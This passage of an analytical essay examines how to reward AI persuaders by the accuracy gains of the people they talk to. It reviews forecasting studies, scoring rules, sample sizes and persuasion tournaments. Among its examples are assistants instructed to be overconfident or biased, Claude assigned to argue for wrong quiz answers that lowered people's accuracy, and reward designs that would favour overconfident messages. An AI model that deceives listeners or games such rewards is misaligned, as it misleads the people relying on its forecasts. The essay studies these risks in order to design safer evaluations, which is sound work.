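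The most important control is showing people the bare number, because that alone may account for most of the gain. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revising a forecast gave a displayed AI recommendation an estimated weight of 0.55 to 0.65. With a weight of 0.6, Ana would move from 0.5 to 0.68 after seeing only "80%". By the formula above, she would already have 84% of the possible gain. A ten-minute explanation that brought her to 0.8 would add only 0.0144.

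Explanations can also make people follow an AI more often without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and didn't significantly change people's accuracy.

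Jones and colleagues found a starker version of the problem when they compared a conversation with a one-line message giving the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, where the AI was always wrong and the students had been confidently right, the conversation persuaded 42% of them and the one-line message 17%, so all the extra persuasion moved students from a right answer to a wrong one. The students were choosing between two answers, so the results don't show how people would adjust a probability, but they do show why a tester should compare accuracy as well as how much people change their beliefs.

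### Getting usable numbers from listeners

Many people round their probabilities. If credences are spread evenly and listeners round to the nearest ten percentage points, rounding adds only about 0.0008 to the average Brier score. Rounding also hides small changes, which is a bigger problem. Someone who moves from 52% to 54% reports 50% both times. A box that accepts any whole percentage is better than a menu of multiples of ten.

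An answer of 50% can mean "as likely as not" or "I have no idea". The tester can ask listeners which they meant and report the two groups separately. If the "no idea" listeners would have improved their forecasts just by thinking for a moment, a control group that thinks about the question without talking to the AI will improve by the same amount. Subtracting the control group's gain keeps the AI from getting credit for that improvement.

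Listeners who answer 0% or 100% also need a follow-up question, such as whether they think their chance of being wrong is nearer 1 in 100, nearer 1 in 1,000, or really zero. This recovers differences that rounding hides and reduces the number of infinite log penalties. The tester must ask the follow-up in both groups, because the question itself may make people less certain.

Some listeners rush through the study just to finish it. Jones and colleagues excluded 65 of 486 participants from one experiment for failing easy questions, using outside sources or answering too fast. Such checks work best before random assignment. Schoenegger and colleagues also excluded people who never engaged with their assigned assistant. This is riskier because, if an entertaining AI holds the attention of bored people who would have ignored a dull one, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. It is safer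 to count everyone, even though listeners who answer 50% both before and after the conversation pull the average gain towards zero.

### Paying for honest answers

Paying listeners for accuracy gives them a reason to care about their forecasts, and a proper scoring rule means they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose Ana receives £5 × (1 − Brier score) and believes an event has a probability of 0.8. She expects £4.20 if she reports 0.8 and £4.15 if she reports 0.7. The difference is only five pence, so the payment probably helps more by showing her that accuracy matters than by penalising careless answers.

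The scheme also assumes that she doesn't mind risk. Saying 0.8 earns her £4.80 or £1.80, while saying 0.5 earns £3.75 whatever happens, and a cautious person might prefer the certain sum. The remedy is to give her a chance of winning a fixed prize equal to 1 minus her Brier score. If she believes 0.8, saying so gives her an 84% chance of winning overall, while saying 0.5 gives her 75%, so anyone who wants the prize should answer honestly, however cautious they are.

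A tester should never pay listeners by the gain score, because listeners choose their own baselines and could raise their expected gain by giving a bad first answer. If Ana started by saying 0% and ended at 80%, her expected gain would be 0.64 instead of 0.09. The persuader can't do the same, since it can't change a baseline that the tester has already recorded. The tester can remove the listener's incentive by paying her for the accuracy of only one of her two answers, picked at random afterwards.

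Many organisers prefer one large prize for the best forecaster. Such a prize tempts listeners, like persuaders, to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast often has a better chance of coming first than an honest one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Jens Witkowski and colleagues, proves that a contest cannot always make honesty the strictly best strategy unless it picks its winner partly by chance.

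Schoenegger and colleagues reduced the problem by awarding three $100 prizes at random among the ten best scorers. Coming first was worth no more than coming tenth, so nobody had a reason to gamble for first place. But a listener still had to finish in the top ten out of about a thousand to have a chance at a prize, which left some incentive to gamble.

Witkowski and colleagues remove that incentive by giving everyone a chance. With n listeners, each one's chance of winning is

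1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, or another proper score that stays between 0 and 1. If Ana is one of ten listeners and the others average 0.75, she expects a 10.9% chance from an honest 0.8 and a 10.5% chance from claiming certainty. The cost is that the prize depends mostly on luck, because even a perfect forecaster gets at most twice an equal share. For measuring beliefs that is acceptable, since the tester needs honest answers more than a deserving winner.

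### How many questions a test needs

Even when answers are perfectly honest, the score still depends partly on luck in how events turn out. In the interest-rate example, moving a listener from 0.5 to the well-founded 0.6 either gained 0.09 or lost 0.11, for an average gain of 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098, nearly ten times the average gain.

The nearly 400 questions that bring this average to twice its standard error would still leave a tester with almost an even chance of missing the effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. This requires the average to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

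n = (2.8 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 750 questions

The number falls quickly when the AI has more to teach. In the table, the final credence always equals the event's true chance.

| Baseline → final credence | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | about 3,100 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.098 | about 750 |
| 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.183 | about 165 |
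| 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.240 | about 56 |

These figures assume that the control group's forecasts don't change. If people reach 0.55 by thinking on their own, the AI's advantage on an event with a probability of 0.6 is only 0.0025. Detecting that advantage takes about 3,000 questions, even when both groups discuss the same questions.

Recruiting more listeners for each question is a poor substitute for adding questions. If a thousand people move from 0.5 to 0.6 on the same question, they all gain 0.09 or all lose 0.11, and the tester has learned about only one outcome. A test with 750 conversations could cover 750 questions once each, or 15 questions with 50 listeners each. With 15 questions, the standard error is at least 0.025, which is two and a half times the effect. Extra listeners help average out misreadings and differences in trust, and asking twice also reduces that noise, but neither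 reduces the luck in the outcomes.

Questions must also be independent. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if every event is a copy of the first, adding events doesn't help identify the best forecaster. Three questions about the same election are close to being copies. Schoenegger and colleagues based their sample size on the number of participants. All of the roughly 1,150 participants answered the same six questions, so the precision of the results applies to those six rather than to forecasting questions in general.

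A single conversation's score is therefore very weak evidence about its quality. An AI that correctly moves a listener from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a negative score 40% of the time. An AI that wrongly moves her to 0.4 gets a positive score, also 40% of the time. If half the conversations are of each kind, a positive score raises the probability that a conversation was good from 50% to only 60%. Choosing the top-scoring conversations as examples to imitate would include many that misled people and scored well by luck.

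Training can still use such noisy rewards because it averages over many conversations, but those conversations need to cover many questions. If a thousand conversations concern only ten events, each with a 0.6 chance of happening, and eight of them happen, the rewards will favour messages that lead listeners to forecast 0.8.

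## Estimating the gain from studies of people forecasting with AI help

Studies of people forecasting with AI help give only a rough estimate of the gain a developer should expect from a test like this. Two large experiments scored guesses at quantities and right answers in a quiz, instead of applying the Brier score to people's probabilities. A pilot did apply it, but had only 77 participants in its main analysis.

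### Six quantities and two assistants

On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average. After exclusions, 991 participants remained.

Each participant could consult one of three chatbots. Two of them ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The researchers instructed one of these to act as a superforecaster, starting from base rates, adjusting for the details of the case and stating its uncertainty, and the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

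The researchers measured the absolute gap between each guess and the true value, then divided it by the standard deviation in the control group so they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The assistants reduced error by 24% and 28% respectively, and the difference between them was not significant.

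These figures can't be converted into Brier scores, because they measure the error in a single guess at a quantity rather than in a probability. Someone who lowers a guess at the number of flights from a million to 120,000 has learned a lot about flights but may still have no idea how likely the number is to exceed 130,000. Absolute error is a reasonable score for such guesses, because a person minimises it by stating the median of what they expect. The researchers also collected a few probabilities, including the chance that US petrol would pass $4 a gallon, and scored them with the Brier score, but they asked for these before the main task and used them only to sort participants by skill. More skilled participants gained about as much from the assistants as less skilled ones.

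The next table shows each assistant's error when the researchers simply gave it the question, and the average error of the people in each group.

| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
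| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

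The superforecasting assistant's own forecast was closer on all six questions, yet its users did better than the biased assistant's users on only three.

Six questions are too few to estimate how large the benefit is in general. Schoenegger and colleagues' 95% interval for the superforecasting assistant's advantage over the control is 0.14 to 0.28, but it reflects differences among participants. If we treat the six questions as the sample instead, the interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.40. For the biased assistant, it is −0.02 to 0.51, which includes zero benefit.

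The results also depend heavily on the Bitcoin question, which asked for the hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. The researchers suspect that many people confused this with Bitcoin's price in dollars. Without that question, the average errors were 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.47 with the biased one and 0.67 in the control group. The gains were then 41% and 29%, and the difference between the two assistants became significant. Dropping the question seems reasonable, but the researchers decided to do so after seeing the data, and the ranking of the assistants needs to be replicated because it depends on one question in six.

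### Why biased advice helped

The flights question suggests an explanation. The biased assistant's own forecast was 46% too high, but its users had an average error of only 0.03. That number is so small because the error is measured in units set by the control group's wild guesses. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups differed by up to three orders of magnitude on some questions. Even a biased assistant can keep someone who has no idea how many flights there are from guessing a hundred times too many.

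The median forecast in each group supports this explanation, because a median largely ignores wild guesses. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. Biased advice therefore reduced people's average error while making the group's middle forecast nearly twice as wrong. It removed the wild guesses, which a median would have ignored anyway, and moved many people in the same wrong direction. (With the Bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's group had the best median, so this result also depends on leaving it out.)

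Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through numbers and uncertainties may have made people think harder. That could be true, but the control chatbot was both weaker and barred from forecasting, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of seeing a rough figure. Including a group that saw only the assistant's number would have helped to distinguish the two.

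A persuader scored on listeners' probabilities could benefit in the same way. Suppose the tram has a 0.8 chance of opening on time and an overconfident AI leaves every listener certain that it will. With a misinformed listener who started at 0.1, its expected gain is 0.45, compared with 0.49 for an AI that brings the listener to 0.8. With Ana, who started at 0.5, the expected gains are 0.05 and 0.09. Overconfidence reduces the expected gain by 0.04 in both cases, but this is only 8% of the possible gain with the misinformed listener and 44% with Ana. A large gain among people who know very little is therefore weak evidence that an AI is well calibrated. To detect bias, a tester should compare two AIs on the same questions, with listeners who already have a reasonable idea of the answer.

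### When an AI argues for an assigned answer

The biased assistant was unreliable, but nobody had told it which wrong answer to promote. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuaders that did have an assigned answer. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, drawn from sets on trivia, illusions and future events. Some took it alone, and others chatted during it with either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

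People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced a similar rise and fall.

If half the questions had a truthful persuader and half a deceptive one, average accuracy would be about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, so Claude's greater skill at persuasion didn't make people more accurate overall. Whether their accuracy rose or fell depended on which answer Claude had to defend. When a developer trains a persuader, that depends on the reward.

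The results can also be used to roughly compare an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything, as Finnveden proposed. People working alone got 70.2% of answers right and 29.8% wrong. A truthful Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers, while a deceptive Claude turned a net 22% of the right answers into wrong ones. True answers therefore had an advantage of about two to one. Part of this advantage must exist because people who know an answer are harder to talk out of it, so it might disappear on questions where nobody has prior knowledge.

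Listeners also became more cautious. Their compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But this caution protects people only if they sometimes know the answer already, and most people who ask for a forecast don't know it.

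Like the right-side reward, the share of correct answers doesn't penalise a persuader for making people too sure. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage over human persuaders was partly associated with its heavier use of words like "absolutely" and "completely". That style carries no penalty for a truthful persuader in a quiz with fixed answers, but a Brier score would penalise it if the questions were about events with a 0.8 chance of happening. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, so a reanalysis could apply a proper score to the same answers.

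### A pilot that scored probabilities

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) scored people's probabilities for 30 live contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. In the main study, 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and each of the other fourteen had access to one of four language models. Each team discussed ten randomly drawn questions, but everyone entered their own forecasts. Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, but the table shows them on the usual scale.

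| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

One interpretation of the last group's results is that a minority of people can combine their reasoning with an AI's and forecast better than the AI alone. The group's average was better than any of the four models', though its difference from the models' overall average fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Ming links this style of working more to curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at taking other people's perspectives than to raw cognitive ability.

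The table can't show that a style caused a score, because Ming sorted people into the three styles after the fact, from records of how they worked. People who reason back and forth may just be better forecasters. The questions also came from a public market, and anyone who looked up the price and repeated it would have scored about 0.035 without help from an AI.

The individual scores also vary surprisingly little. Ming reports a 95% interval of 0.144 to 0.150 for the 35 people without AI, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.009 between them. Each person answered only ten questions, so luck alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 for a calibrated forecaster with this average. Teammates answered the same questions, but different teams were given different ones. Ming acknowledges the low variance, and also excluded one participant whose Brier score was negative,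 which is impossible for an average of squares. A larger preregistered replication is in preparation, and the exact figures deserve little weight until its results are available.

Taken together, without sorting, the 42 people with AI access averaged a Brier penalty of 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without it and far worse than the models alone. They would probably have done better by making their own forecasts and then moving exactly halfway to the AI's. Because the Brier penalty is a square, the penalty for the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their two penalties, so this rule should have scored about (0.147 + 0.055)/2 = 0.101 or better. Most of the shortfall came from the nine people who used the AI to check their guesses. They scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

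Ming also tested a model that asked questions instead of giving answers, using a separate pool of 30 people. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% in the main study. But those who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 0.149, no better than people without AI, and participants rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. This suggests that an AI with a good forecast should tell people the forecast, even if it also asks them questions.

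### How accurate AI is on its own

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April of that year. Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, the first time an AI had done so. It combines several models, which break each question into parts, search for recent information and produce a joint forecast.

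"Parity" here means that the institute could not detect a difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with new systems. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

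Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. It also asks whether the best systems are mostly repeating market prices. An earlier ForecastBench analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. The same question applies to the superforecasters. When Dominus tested every entry against the market price, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, but neither was shown to beat it.

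Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having ten professional forecasters compete against AI bots each season. Its scores are differences per question, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. In summer 2026, the best ten bots, working as a team, scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The equivalent score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). Neither 2026 season fits the statement in Good Judgment's post that the Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin".

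The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the best bots. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup, in late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

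These results describe the best systems, and an ordinary chatbot may be much worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. The type of question matters too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report in which many forecasters say that AI excels where data are plentiful, as in weather, sport and finance, and struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. Still, most listeners are not superforecasters, and a leading system now forecasts public events much better than the typical person who talks with it.

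### What the listener adds

The more accurate the AI is, the easier it becomes for a listener to make its forecast worse. Suppose that Ana's forecasts typically miss the well-founded probability by 0.2, in either direction, and the AI's miss by 0.1. Ignoring the part of the Brier score that nobody can avoid, the average penalty is 0.04 for Ana alone and 0.01 for the AI alone. People in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gave a single displayed AI forecast a weight of about 0.6. If Ana does the same and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, her penalty is

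0.4² × 0.04 + 0.6² × 0.01 = 0.01

She has improved greatly but only equals the AI. A weight of 0.2 on her own view would make her slightly better than the AI, with a penalty of 0.008. If her errors correlate at 0.5 with the AI's, a weight of 0.4 on her own view raises the penalty to 0.0148, and she would do best to ignore her own view.

Actual listeners hold on to their own views even when they have more advice. In the same study, people who saw recommendations from two AIs still gave their initial forecast a weight of 0.35, though only 69 people took part. The weight people give an AI also varies with how confident they are in themselves and how accurate they think the AI is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people viewed 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Someone 30 points more confident in their own judgment,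 on a scale of 0 to 100, gave the AI about 0.08 less weight. Someone who believed that the AI was 20 points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more. These are correlations, but they suggest that a persuader's score will depend partly on its reputation, so an excellent forecaster could score below a mediocre one that people trust more.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose accuracy they don't know. In their simplest model, the person and the AI each have a noisy signal of the truth, with normally distributed errors. The person can easily see how the two signals relate to each other, but not how closely the AI's follows the truth. A fixed rule that puts some positive weight on the AI's new information, and is certain to beat ignoring the AI, exists only if

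c < d × v

Here d is the smallest covariance (a measure of how closely two things move together) that the person is willing to assume between the AI's signal and the truth. c is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and v is the fraction of the variance in the person's signal that is noise.

If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, c is zero or negative, and the person can benefit from any AI that is known to be at least slightly informative. If the errors tend to agree, a benefit requires a better AI or a less skilled person. With d at 0.4, for example, c must be below 0.2 for a person with v at 0.5, and below 0.08 for a more skilled person with v at 0.2. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions in forecasting and social science and found that the errors were positively correlated, which makes it harder for the person to benefit.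 Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

This result combines theory with existing data, so it doesn't show how people behave in a conversation. It also concerns guaranteed benefits, and a person could still benefit on average without a guarantee. Byun and Wilder show that if the AI's accuracy is known, a person can benefit from any information in its forecast that they don't already have. Publishing an AI's past scores on similar questions would therefore help listeners decide how much weight to give it.

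Some evidence suggests that expert judgment still adds something. According to Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' predictions, they were certain of a rate cut before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, while market odds were in the low 90s and an AI system's forecast fluctuated below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but on the Brier scale the superforecasters' advantage over a 90% forecast was only 0.01, on one event, and one wrong forecast at 100% would cancel 19 such successes. The four professionals at the top of the Metaculus summer ranking are better evidence, but they show what unusually skilled people can do, and most listeners have no such record.

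An ordinary listener can add information that the AI doesn't have. Suppose the AI puts the tram's chance of opening on time at 0.8, but Ana's cousin has just told her that the contractor sent the signalling crew home. With both pieces of information, the well-founded probability is 0.4. If the AI persuades her to forecast 0.8, she incurs an avoidable penalty of 0.16. If it first asks what she has heard and they arrive at 0.4 together, she avoids that penalty. A reward based on her final forecast gives the AI a reason to ask, whereas a reward for moving her to the AI's own number would not. Ming's notes on the people who beat the models describe a similar division of labour, in which the people looked for things that might intervene or that the market might have missed, and the AI supplied the data.

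People and algorithms can also trade in the same prediction market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) applies this approach to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate. In such a market, each person's information can affect the forecast without the AI having to persuade anyone. That may be a better way to produce one accurate number, but it doesn't show what Ana herself believes when she decides about her parking permit.

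A test of a persuader should therefore report the AI's own score, its listeners' scores with and without its help, and the score of a mechanical average of the AI's forecasts and the listeners' baseline forecasts. In Ming's pilot, the AI scored 0.055, and its listeners scored 0.136 with its help and 0.147 without it. The average would score about 0.101 or better. An AI with scores like these forecasts far more accurately than the listeners it helps, and its developer would gain more by improving how it communicates than by making its forecasts more accurate.

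## Learning from tournaments that rewarded persuasive explanations

The closest human precedent for this kind of scoring comes from forecasting tournaments. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues worried that a policymaker who hears only a probability, such as "42%", has little reason to believe it, so they wanted forecasters to compete at explaining as well as predicting. Because a prize for the most convincing explanation could go to a persuasive forecaster who was wrong, they proposed to judge each explanation by whether it made its readers' forecasts more accurate.

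### The proposed contest

In their "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", two teams forecast the same events and exchange explanations. Each team tries to choose explanations that will move the other team's forecasts in the right direction. Suppose reader n gives an event probability pₙ, reads an explanation and then changes the forecast by Δₙ. If yₙ is the outcome, the explanation's score over N readings is

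Persuasiveness = (1/N) Σ [(pₙ − yₙ)² − (pₙ + Δₙ − yₙ)²]

This is the gain score averaged over readers, though the proposal also allows log scores. Suppose an explanation about the tram moves one reader from 0.5 to 0.8 and another from 0.9 to 0.8, and leaves a third at 0.5. If the tram opens, the three gains are 0.21, −0.03 and 0, for an average of 0.06. If it doesn't, the average is −0.07. "Persuasiveness" is an odd name for this quantity, since an explanation that convinces everyone of something false gets a negative score.

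The formula gives writers a reason to be helpful. Readers also need a reason to accept good explanations and reject bad ones, so the proposal scores them on their own accuracy. Karger and colleagues also expect reputation to matter, because a team whose best explanations made others less accurate would soon lose its audience. They suggest a second round after the events resolve, in which the teams explain what each side got right and wrong.

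Credit is hard to divide when people read several explanations. If two explanations contain the same fact, and either would move Ana from 0.5 to the well-founded 0.8, the one she reads first earns an expected 0.09 and the other earns nothing. Showing them in random order gives both the same expected credit, but then someone who copies a good explanation gets half the credit for it.

### What the tournament paid for

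The researchers tried a version of the idea the same year. According to *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment form from Phil Tetlock's research team, participants would compete on both the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their written rationales. The event became the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams counts 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. A similar post by Rose Hadshar swaps the last two figures, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams's count must be right.

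The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts and rationales in teams. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described most of the payments in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

| What participants produced | What earned money |
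|---|---|
| Short-run forecasts | Accuracy under a proper scoring rule, with bonuses in 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own forecasts of long-run existential risks | Nothing |
| Predictions of other participants' long-run forecasts | Closeness to what superforecasters and experts said |
| Written rationales | Prizes for good or persuasive rationales |

The organisers' posts are vague about the last row. Hadshar says the process aimed to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but describes the reward only as prizes for good rationales. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mentions bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted others' forecasts well. Neither post gives a formula. For questions about 2050 and 2100, the prizes can't have depended on measured gains in accuracy, because the 2022 formula can't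 be applied until the outcome is known. The tournament therefore shows what happened when people could earn money by persuading one another, but it was not a clean test of the formula.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The groups disagreed most about AI. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups together, but Avital Morris reports in another post written with the institute that participants disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that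 neither side materially moved the other.

Their 2025 paper suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that would resolve too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Participants who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since someone can sincerely believe that AI will become dangerous only after 2030.

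The payments may also have contributed. Although the writers had an incentive to persuade, the readers had no financial incentive to listen on the most disputed questions. A superforecaster who found an expert's argument convincing earned nothing for changing their own forecast for 2100. Anyone who expected the other superforecasters to leave their forecasts unchanged did best by predicting that they would.

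Even with a known outcome, the squared version of the 2022 formula would have rewarded settling this dispute very little. If 3% were the right probability, moving a superforecaster there from 0.38% would bring an expected gain of only 0.0007. If 0.38% were right, moving an expert there from 3% would bring the same gain. Moving someone from 50% to a correct 60% would bring about fifteen times as much. With the log score, the expected gains from the two corrections would be 0.036 and 0.019, compared with 0.020 for the move to 60%. Karger and colleagues recommend log scores for forecasts of existential risks for the same reason.

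Some participants blamed the format. Responding to the institute's announcement, they described slow exchanges in comment threads, waits of more than a week for feedback, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger also noted that the organisers had not set minimum hours for discussion or guided people towards the source of their disagreements.

A later project makes the format a less likely explanation. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, and Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point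 gap.

The discussion still showed that much of the two groups' disagreement was about timing. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. A gain score would give almost no credit for this finding, because hardly anyone's forecast changed.

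These participants had firm views, and the later project chose people for their disagreement, so an AI should find ordinary listeners easier to persuade. But rewarding an AI for other people's accuracy doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their forecast. If every message in a GRPO group leaves the surrogate reader's forecast unchanged, all the rewards in the group are equal and the AI learns nothing from it. A developer should therefore track how far forecasts move as well as the average gain. An average gain near zero could mean that the messages changed no one's forecast, or that they helped some people and misled others.

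### Which side should have moved

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but their errors differed by subject. The first four rows of the table show the probability each group gave to the AI result that occurred, and the last two show median forecasts.

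| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| AI gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |
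| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

If the experts had persuaded the superforecasters to adopt their forecasts, the superforecasters' average gain on the four AI questions would have been about 0.24 (treating each result as a yes-or-no event), which is a very large improvement. On hydrogen and carbon capture, adopting the experts' forecasts would have made the superforecasters less accurate. A reward for moving the other side would have gone to the experts in all six cases, while a reward for accuracy would have gone to them only for the AI questions. The four AI results are weak evidence that the AI experts were better forecasters in general, because a single surprise, faster AI progress than either group expected, could explain them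 all.

Nor do the resolved questions show who was right about extinction. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

The tournaments do suggest a demanding standard for any explanation, which is the accuracy a forecaster could gain by copying the median forecast. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and someone could have copied it without reading any arguments.

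### What readers value in an explanation

The tournament produced more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, which the organisers hoped to compare with forecast accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* makes this comparison using older rationales, from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each of 55,463 forecasts with rationales for 60 patterns of reasoning, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. The researchers then compared these scores with each forecast's accuracy relative to the median of recent forecasts on the same question.

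Rationales for more accurate forecasts tended to include concrete facts, attention to timing, and reasoning that matched the stated probability. Extreme confidence, gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided use of evidence were more common in rationales for less accurate forecasts. A rationale's length barely correlated with the forecast's accuracy. A score combining the patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and a similar combination correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season, which depends less on luck.

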